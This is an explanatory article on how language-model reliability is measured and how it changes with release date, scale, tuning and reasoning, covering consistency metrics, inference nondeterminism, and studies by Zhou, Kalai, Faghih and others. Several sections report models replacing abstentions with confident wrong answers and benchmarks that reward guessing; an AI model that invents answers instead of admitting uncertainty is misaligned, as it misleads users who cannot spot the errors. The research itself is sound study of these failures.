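# How the reliability of language models changes with training date, model scale and reasoning capability

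## What reliability means and how it is measured

Developers mostly compare large language models by accuracy, the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right, averaged over attempts. Reliability is how far a user can count on the model's behaviour across repeated attempts, changed wording and changed conditions. A model can become much more accurate and still answer the same question correctly for one user and wrongly for the next. Whether such failures become rarer as models become newer, larger and better at reasoning has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on what researchers choose to measure.

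Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia five times, in identical words and in a fresh conversation each time, and the model answers Canberra four times and Sydney once. Its accuracy on the question is 80%, but it lacks run-to-run consistency, which means giving the same result each time the input is identical. Now suppose the user asks a second model the same question in five different wordings ("Which city is Australia's capital?", "Name the capital city of Australia" and so on) and repeats each one. The model always answers Canberra to four of the wordings and always answers Sydney to the fifth. Its accuracy is also 80% and its run-to-run consistency is perfect, but it lacks paraphrase consistency, which means giving the same result when the wording changes and the meaning does not. A model that answered Sydney to every wording on every attempt would have both kinds of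 consistency, even though its accuracy would be zero.

The same thing happens with agents, which are models that work through software tools over several steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. An average success rate doesn't show that customers with the same claim get different treatment.

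Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a given time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure (an agent can reach the right outcome by a forbidden step), what mix of requests an agent will meet, or under which conditions a guarantee should hold. Researchers therefore measure behaviours that stand in for reliability, and they choose different ones in each study, with Rabanser and colleagues using twelve measures.

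Calibration, a related property, is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence in each of a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct.

### Four measures from one probability

Most of the measures in use follow from a single quantity. Give each question a success probability p, the share of attempts the model would get right if someone put the question to it a very large number of times, and assume that the attempts do not influence one another. Then, averaging over all the questions in a test:

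- accuracy is the mean of p;
- the all-correct rate over k attempts is the mean of p^k;
- the any-correct rate over k attempts is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)².

The any-correct rate, written pass@k, is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. It comes from programming tests, where automatic checks can pick out the one working solution among many failed ones. A customer has no such checks to pick out a successful attempt, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the all-correct rate in *τ-bench*. This rate, written pass^k, is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. In their benchmark, an agent handles requests from a second language model playing a shopper or an airline passenger, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the one correct state. The simulated customer phrases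 things differently each time, so the all-correct rate in τ-bench combines run-to-run variation with some variation in the wording of the input.

GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's leading models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial and about 25% in all of eight trials. Comparing these rates gives a rough idea of how the failures were spread across tasks. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving each task in any trial, it would have solved about 2% (0.61^8) in all eight. If it had always solved the same tasks, the rate would have stayed at 61%. The measured 25% lies between the two, which fits a model that solves some tasks nearly every time and many others only occasionally.

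In practice p is unknown, so researchers estimate it from a handful of runs. To estimate the all-correct rate, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count c successes, and compute the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This fraction is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C counts combinations. Raising the observed share of successes to the power k would overstate the rate on average. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, the fraction is 56 / 252, or 22%, whereas 0.8^5 is 33%. For the any-correct rate, they subtract from 1 the fraction of groups that contain only failures. As k grows, the all-correct rate can only fall and the any-correct rate can only rise, so figures from two studies are comparable only at the same k.

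Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency from the variance in a model's results on a task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of a single attempt has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A model that always fails a task therefore scores 1 on it, the same as a model that always succeeds, and a model that succeeds half the time scores 0.

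Plotting the any-correct and all-correct rates against the number of attempts, k, shows how much a model's success depends on luck. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data-analysis agents, ran three models ten times on each of 45 tasks. On tasks marked right or wrong, the two curves for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were nearly flat and close together. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, they were far apart by k = 5, because the any-correct rate had risen towards Astra's while the all-correct rate had fallen. On tasks that required an interval estimate, however, the error of Astra's worst attempt rose steeply as k grew. Three models and 45 tasks are too few to establish a trend, but the results illustrate how models can look close to the leader when judged by their best attempts and much weaker when judged by all of them.

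Reliability can also be measured across different wordings of a question instead of repeated attempts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model on each question in its original form and in several paraphrases, and reports the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording (A_strict) and in at least one (A_any). The formulas above hold only loosely here, since paraphrases are particular inputs and hardly independent draws. The study also reports a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer over its paraphrases. This rate captures changes that cancel out in the average. If paraphrasing turns 10 answers in 100 from right to wrong and 10 others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the mismatch rate is 20%.

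Papers define "consistency" in different ways. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, uses it for the share of questions a model answers correctly in all ten runs, so a question the model always gets wrong lowers the score. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, uses "consistency rate" for the share of problems with the same prediction in all three runs, right or wrong; OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 93.6% on one set of 203 problems in the plainest condition. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), which tests code for cloud infrastructure, uses a third definition, 1 minus the gap between a model's best and worst attempt. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, shows how the first two are related. The share of cases with the same verdict on every attempt equals the all-correct rate plus the share on which the model repeats the same wrong verdict. Those repeated errors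 can mislead anyone who takes agreement between runs as a sign of truth.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability, and the reverse

Two models can both have 80% accuracy but differ in consistency. Suppose the first always solves the same 80% of the questions and always fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each question on any run. Over five runs, the first has an all-correct rate of 80% and the second 33%. Their outcome consistency is 1 and 0.36, respectively. The table adds three more models, each with a probability of success p that is the same for every question.

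| Model | Accuracy | All-correct rate, 5 runs | Any-correct rate, 5 runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| p = 0.8 on every question | 80% | 33% | over 99.9% | 0.36 |
| p = 0.1 on every question | 10% | 0.001% | 41% | 0.64 |
| p = 0.5 on every question | 50% | 3% | 97% | 0 |
| p = 0.9 on every question | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | 0.64 |

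The first two models differ greatly in practice. The first fails on the same fifth of the tasks in every run, so an operator can identify those tasks and route them to a person. That isn't possible with the second, because its failures fall on different tasks each time. But anyone who can check answers easily would prefer the second model, since five attempts at a task nearly always include a correct one.

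The lower three rows show a weakness of outcome consistency as a measure of progress. The model that is right 10% of the time is as consistent as the one that is right 90% of the time, because it fails as regularly as the other succeeds. Accuracy alone can also change the score, because outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)² for a model with accuracy a. If a series of models improves from 10% to 50% accuracy on a hard benchmark, this minimum drops from 0.64 to 0, and the newer models may look less consistent merely because they solve more tasks. If a series improves from 50% to 90%, its final model must score at least 0.64, however its remaining errors are distributed.

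Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. This is true of outcome consistency in a limited sense, since two models of equal accuracy can get very different scores. But the formula divides by a fixed maximum of 0.25, whatever the model's actual accuracy. They concede that a perfectly accurate model would necessarily be consistent, and reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks. That is a fair reason to measure consistency, but it does not help much in interpreting a trend in which accuracy rose the whole time.

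Some studies try to adjust for accuracy. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the τ-bench tests in Southeast Asian languages, divides the all-correct rate by accuracy. The ratio still penalizes models for low accuracy, although its values in the first worked example, 1 and 0.41, look sensible. When every question has the same probability p of being answered correctly, the ratio over three runs is p², which is 0.01 for the model at 0.1 and 0.81 for the model at 0.9.

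A chance-corrected score does better. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* reports Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between runs with the agreement expected by chance. For answers marked right or wrong over many runs, it amounts to 1 − mean[p(1 − p)] / [a(1 − a)], where p is the share of runs that solve a given problem and a is the overall accuracy. The model that always solves the same 80% of problems scores 1, and all four models with a uniform p score 0, including those at 0.1 and 0.9. The statistic is undefined at 0% or 100% accuracy and becomes erratic close to either.

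Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues estimate outcome consistency from five runs per task, and a task with p = 0.5 will sometimes give the same outcome in all five by chance. With five runs, the expected score for such a task is 0.2 instead of 0, and the second model in the table would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36. Scores are inflated most for the least consistent models, which makes the differences between models look smaller. Models can still be compared if each gets five runs.

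### Why the same input gives different outputs

At each step, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, a process called sampling. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens, with higher values giving unlikely tokens more of a chance. Because every later token depends on the text so far, one unusual draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random, which is called greedy decoding.

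In practice, greedy decoding does not always produce the same output for the same input, although in theory it should. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, with 992 going on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

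The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the order of addition varies with the batch size. The server's load therefore affects the last digits of a model's scores. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one is selected, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

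*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the varying order differently, attributing it to how the graphics chip schedules parallel threads. He and colleagues reply that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives identical results, and that the computation is fixed as long as the batch is fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) give the same explanation as He and colleagues. The best evidence for it is that all 1,000 completions came out identical when He and colleagues swapped in routines that add in the same order at any batch size. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26, which may be why providers do not use them by default.

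How often the effect appears varies a lot. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of a widely used serving program in which 50 trials gave between 1 and 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, depending on the test, and always one in a special deterministic mode. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose output changed at token 58 in a batch of eight identical prompts but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

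Differently worded answers can both be right, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City", so for reliability it matters more how much rounding alone changes accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested this by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in the common 16-bit format BF16. The standard deviation was 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

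Yuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to longer outputs, which let small errors build up over more tokens, and to the many near-ties they found between the two most likely tokens in reasoning models. However, the size of the contrast depends on the test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the two models differed only slightly (1.0 against 0.8 points). On a set of just 30 problems, each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points.

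Sampling and rounding therefore both affect any measure of run-to-run consistency, in proportions that depend on the set-up. Faghih and colleagues use greedy decoding so that changes between paraphrases reflect the wording rather than random sampling, although some rounding noise may remain. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero where they can. Reasoning models offer no temperature setting, so they ran those with the providers' defaults. Differences between reasoning and other models can therefore partly reflect the different sampling settings.

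### Release date, scale and reasoning

Ideally, studies would track progress by training date, because a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, stop changing when training ends. Developers seldom publish that date, so studies use the release date, the day a model became available. Rabanser and colleagues order 15 models this way, from early 2024 to mid-2026. The lag between the two dates can differ from one developer to another, which may put neighbouring models in the wrong order but should matter little over two years. The larger problem is that newer models tend to differ from older ones in several ways at once, including size, data and training method, so a trend over release dates cannot show which of these changes caused it.

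Scale means the number of a model's parameters or, in some studies, the amount of computation used to train it. With families of open models, researchers can vary scale while holding most other things roughly equal. Faghih and colleagues, for example, test six Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Developers of closed models mostly do not disclose parameter counts, so researchers comparing those models have to rely on product tiers and assume that the cheaper model in a line is the smaller one.

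A reasoning model is a model whose developer has trained it to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. Researchers test the effect of reasoning in two ways. Some, like Yuan and colleagues, compare a reasoning model with a separate model that never had this training, so the result also reflects any other differences between the two models. Others take one model with a reasoning mode and switch the mode on and off, or vary how much the model reasons. For example, Rabanser and colleagues list GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 (medium) as separate entries. This second method keeps the parameters fixed, so it isolates the effect of writing out the steps. But a model with the mode off has still been through reasoning training, and its short answers may be more or less steady as a result than those of a model that never had any.

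## Larger and instruction-tuned models: the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023. They found that the larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they had nearly stopped leaving questions unanswered. The paper disputes the common assumption that a model which answers more questions correctly is also easier to rely on.

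They call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that users can predict and work around. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models can add 50-digit numbers, which encourages people to trust them with arithmetic. Users are then surprised when one of these models fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when given "3913 + 92 =". As with outcome consistency, a model that always fails can do well by this standard.

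### The models and the test questions

The 32 models are ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The smallest, GPT-3 ada, has 350 million parameters, and the largest BLOOM models have 176 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, the newest of its models in the set.

Developers of chat assistants first train a raw model, which only continues the text it is given, and then tune it to follow instructions. They may train it on examples of instructions with good responses, or use people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhou and colleagues call such tuning "shaping up", as opposed to "scaling up", which means adding parameters, data and computation. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA-2 models have both a raw and a tuned version with the same initial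 training. These nine pairs let researchers separate the effect of tuning from that of scale.

The questions cover five domains:

- addition: 3,142 sums, with numbers of up to 100 digits;
- anagrams: 1,570 scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters;
- geography: 2,341 questions that ask for the largest city within a given distance of another;
- science: 1,000 basic multiple-choice questions and 544 at graduate level;
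- transformations: 730 practical jobs, such as extracting the domain from an email address or rewriting a conference agenda after shortening the talks.

Zhou and colleagues asked every model each question in 15 natural wordings, at temperature zero. They collected one answer per wording, so their results show how consistent a model is across paraphrases but provide little evidence about its consistency across repeated runs.

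To find out what people consider easy, the researchers surveyed participants online, most of them non-experts. For each domain except science, where human ratings already existed, they chose a measurable feature that tracked people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then converted all five measures to a scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92.

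Simple automatic rules sorted about 4.2 million answers into three categories instead of the usual two: correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category is wider than abstention because it includes refusals, admissions of ignorance and any other output that doesn't answer the question, such as a digression.

### Failures on easy questions

Accuracy fell as human-rated difficulty rose, so people's intuitions about which questions are hard partly predict how models perform. But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions in any domain, after correcting for lucky guesses in the multiple-choice science test. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

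Zhou and colleagues conclude that the newest models in all three families have no range of questions where a user can rely on them. In their results, however, GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. They also acknowledge that the difficulty scores run high in some domains, and all three of the geography questions they print as examples score above 90. A model that fails the easiest questions on such a test is therefore not necessarily failing at something most people can do.

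### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Avoidance fell steeply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022, and incorrect answers replaced much of it. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. The models mostly did not decline more often as questions became harder, which a cautious model would do. The few correlations Zhou and colleagues found between avoidance and difficulty were weak.

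The models' errors matter more because people often fail to spot them. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed participants the models' outputs and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically took between 10 and 40% of wrong answers to be right. SiliconANGLE (2024) gives 10% for easy questions and 40% for difficult ones. Participants judged the answers well only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort.

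### Less sensitivity to wording

The results for paraphrase consistency were better. Zhou and colleagues measure it with a score called prompting stability. They take a question that a model answered correctly in one wording, pick another of the 15 wordings at random, and compute the probability that the answer is still correct. They also compute the probability that an answer that was not correct in one wording is still not correct in another. They then average the two probabilities and rescale the result from a range of 0.5 to 1 to a range of 0 to 100.

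Apart from a factor of 100, the result is algebraically the same as Fleiss' kappa, the chance-corrected score for repeated runs, but computed across wordings instead of runs. Unlike outcome consistency, it does not rise just because accuracy does, so an improvement is more informative.

Tuned models scored higher than raw ones, and the most powerful tuned model in each family scored highest. The difference was large in the GPT family and modest in LLaMA. Raw models, notably GPT-3 davinci, could solve some easy questions only when the wording was carefully chosen. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models' results still varied somewhat with wording at every level of difficulty. Some wordings produced fewer errors than average on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a user who chooses a wording because it works on hard questions may get worse results on easy ones.

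### Whether "less reliable" follows

The claim in the study's title can still hold even though accuracy and paraphrase consistency both went up, because a model that leaves fewer questions unanswered can give more correct answers and also more wrong ones. Suppose an older model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and gives no usable answer to the other 50. Its successor answers 65 correctly, gets 30 wrong and leaves 5 unanswered.

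The newer model's accuracy is more than double the older model's, and a larger share of the answers it gives are right, 68% (65 of 95) against 60% (30 of 50). But it also gives 50% more wrong answers, 30 against 20. When the newer model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 86% of the time (30 of 35), compared with 29% (20 of 70) for the older model. Zhou and colleagues call this rate "ultracrepidarianism", after an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about, and found that it rose considerably with the amount of computation used in training.

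The better model for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer scores one point, a non-answer scores zero and a wrong answer loses w points, the older model scores 30 − 20w and the newer one 65 − 30w, so the newer model scores higher when w is below 3.5. Someone collecting ideas for a quiz would choose the newer model, while a pharmacist checking doses might well choose the older one.

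The older, raw models avoided questions largely by producing output that nobody could interpret as an answer. A raw model that responds to an anagram by listing more anagrams, for example, has not detected the limits of its vocabulary. Tuned models avoided questions less often, but when they did, the response was more likely to be a statement such as "I don't know". Zhou and colleagues welcome this change but note that it was inconsistent and too small to offset the general fall in avoidance.

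So the fall shows that later models replaced useless output, which anyone can recognize, with plausible errors, which many people miss. It does not show that early models could tell when to avoid answering and that later ones lost this ability. The change still harms users, and it supports the narrower claim by Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that the models are increasingly unreliable "from a human point of view".

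### Criticism and replies

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected four researchers' reactions to a study in *Nature*. Three of them pointed out limitations, most often that the models were out of date. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that the journal received the paper in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Haya thought the conclusions would probably extend to GPT-4o, which works much like its predecessors, but he doubted they applied to o1. When he tried some of the published examples on o1-preview by hand, it did much better on problems GPT-4 had failed.

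Zhou and colleagues answered with examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. All four models also answered a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

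These examples show that the problems still occurred, but not whether they had become rarer, because Zhou and colleagues selected them to illustrate failures and gave no failure rates. Haya's informal test has the same weakness in the other direction. Researchers have since tested newer models on easy questions more systematically, for example in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026).

Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia also objected to the choice of tasks. He said that sums, anagrams and distances between cities are particularly difficult for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for these tasks. This is a fair objection to three of the five domains. It applies less to the transformation tasks, which Zhou and colleagues modelled on real office work, and the GPT and LLaMA models failed on some of the easiest of those too.

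Josep Curto, of the same university, noted that the human participants were not experts. Zhou and colleagues had already listed this as a limitation, and explained that they wanted one population to judge the difficulty of every domain. "Easy for people" in the 2024 study therefore means easy in the judgement of one online sample. Several of them later returned to the problem in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which combined the human data from the 2024 study, now called ReliabilityBench, with results from school and cognitive tests. Because comparisons with "humans" often rely on whichever narrow group was easiest to recruit, they used a language model to estimate how the whole world population would perform on each question.

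### The same exchange between reasoning models

In April 2025, OpenAI published figures that show a similar trade-off between two of its reasoning models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a report on safety tests, compares the new models with o1 on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA asks about public facts about people, and SimpleQA contains about 4,000 short questions on varied subjects. OpenAI reported accuracy and the hallucination rate, which is how often the model made up an answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

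| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Hallucinated, as a share of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

The derived columns assume that both rates are shares of all questions. OpenAI's description is ambiguous because it also mentions accuracy on attempted answers. But if both rates were shares of attempted answers only, they should add up to about 100% for every model, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 63%.

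On PersonQA, the hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, while accuracy also rose. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and incorrect, but says the cause needs more research. The figures fit this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1, with a net gain of 12 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. About 41% of the additional answers were therefore right, compared with about 75% of o1's answers. We would expect this drop if o1 had been not answering the questions it was least likely to get right.

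By the scoring rule used above, o3 beats o1 on PersonQA only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 points. A user who considers an error as bad as a correct answer is good would therefore be better off with o1, the older model. The two models differ less on SimpleQA, partly because o1 already answered about 91% of the questions.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received. PersonQA is an internal test, and he could find no further details about it, so outsiders cannot check whether its questions resemble what people ask. The comparison also cannot be used to tell whether reasoning itself causes more hallucination, because o1 and o3 are both reasoning models.

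### Why guessing pays

Zhou and colleagues suggested that tuning had reduced avoidance because it usually penalized answers that hedged or sounded uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives a similar explanation and attributes much of the problem to benchmarks. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure the model is. With a 10% chance of being right, a model gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore rank higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty.

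If a wrong answer loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than w / (1 + w), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention. They think adding a few hallucination tests would do little while the leaderboards that developers compete on still reward guessing.

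Guessing can also make a model's answers less consistent from one run to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had abstained each time, its responses would have been consistent and misled nobody.

This argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how strongly that reward affects training. However, Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that tuning with human feedback and related methods has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

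### Separating scale from tuning

The nine matched pairs of raw and tuned models give the best evidence on why incorrect answers replaced non-answers. In the LLaMA and BLOOM families, the tuned models avoided far fewer questions than the raw models and gave far more incorrect answers. The models in each pair have the same size and initial training, so the difference comes from the tuning. The tuned BLOOM models were fine-tuned on a large mixture of tasks but not trained on human preferences. Practice at producing answers may therefore be enough to reduce avoidance, even without human raters who dislike hedging.

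Among raw models, incorrect answers became considerably more common as training computation increased. Much of this increase could simply mean that larger raw models are better at recognizing that a question calls for an answer, since much of their avoidance was unusable text. The result for tuned models is harder to dismiss, because with more computation their accuracy rose and their non-answers fell, but their share of incorrect answers did not fall.

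OpenAI's later figures suggest that a larger model can still make fewer errors. o3 made fewer errors than o4-mini on both tests, and OpenAI attributes o4-mini's high hallucination rate on PersonQA to its smaller size, which leaves it with less knowledge of the world. But size alone can't eliminate errors about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That proportion depends on the data, not on the number of parameters.

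Tuning seems to have improved paraphrase consistency more than size did. GPT-3 davinci and its three tuned successors all have 175 billion parameters, and the large improvement in the GPT family came between the raw model and the tuned ones. Size may also have helped, since the most powerful tuned model in each family was the most stable, but those models often differ from their predecessors in more than size. Faghih and colleagues' tests of six Qwen3 sizes better isolate the effect of size.

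Neither scaling nor instruction tuning eliminated failures on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect these failures persist because developers add increasingly difficult training data and aim for high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without answering every easy question correctly. They did not test this explanation. The abstention rate seems easier for developers to change, since o1 and o3 had nearly equal accuracy on SimpleQA, but o1 left more than four times as many PersonQA questions unanswered.

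## Reworded questions and instructions: six sizes of Qwen3, with and without reasoning

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded, using 328 fill-in-the-blank phrasings for 38 kinds of fact. Every model tested had poor consistency, although the results varied a lot between kinds of fact. The test was narrow because models had to choose answers from a fixed list of candidates, as *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points with LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and instruction-tuned models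 were still sensitive to formatting, but this leaves open whether the sensitivity shrinks with size.

Faghih and colleagues come closer to an answer. They tested six sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning mode on and off, and had the models give free-form responses.

### Making and checking the paraphrases

The questions were random samples from four datasets: 1,129 from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, and GSM8K contains school-level word problems.

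OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each question several times. For some paraphrases it was given a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, and for others a tone, such as casual or polite. Faghih and colleagues then discarded any version if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same thing as the original. Finally, a smaller model trained to recognize when one sentence implies another had to classify the version and the original as implying each other.

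Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs and 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. Each GSM8K problem had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If the other 7.6% are paraphrases that changed the problem, and they are spread at random, nearly half of the GSM8K problems have at least one (1 − 0.924^8.4 = 49%). A model that reads such a paraphrase correctly will seem inconsistent.

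A stricter check suggests that flawed paraphrases raised the mismatch rates of the stronger models. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 4.1% to 2.9%. The rate for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Flawed paraphrases therefore seem to account for perhaps a third of the mismatches in the best models and few in the weakest, which makes the benefit of scale look smaller than it is.

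The 13 models were the six Qwen3 sizes, Qwen-2.5 7B, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and four models from OpenAI. The newest proprietary model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, more than a year before the study appeared. All 13 models used greedy decoding. For the two factual datasets, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

### Right in one wording and right in all of them

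GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording, and 58.5% in every wording. So for more than a quarter of the questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording.

Without reasoning, the gap between the any-correct and all-correct rates on TruthfulQA was 35 points for Qwen3-0.6B, 46 points for the 4B model and 31 points for the 32B model. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern on the other datasets, where models of middling accuracy had the widest gaps. This is partly inevitable, because a model that gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong can't vary much. With reasoning on, the gap for the 32B model narrowed to 18 points, and its all-correct rate rose from 44.1% to 69.8%.

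The all-correct rates on the two mathematics datasets are harder to use because two of the study's appendix tables disagree. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K without reasoning, they give 67.9% and 86.0%. The lower figure is probably correct. When answers are only right or wrong, the all-correct rate equals the any-correct rate minus the share of problems with mixed results. The any-correct rate is 96.7%, and the study's disagreement figures imply mixed results on about 29% of the problems, so the all-correct rate should be about 68%.

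Faghih and colleagues take the any-correct rate as an estimate of what a model knows but cannot always retrieve. They argue that a model could name thousands of cities as the capital of France, so a model that names Paris even once is unlikely to have guessed. The argument is weaker for questions with few plausible answers, such as whether a popular belief is true. It also applies less well to arithmetic, where a model can know the method and still make slips, and each new wording gives it another chance to avoid them. Qwen3-0.6B solved 63% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 87% in at least one wording.

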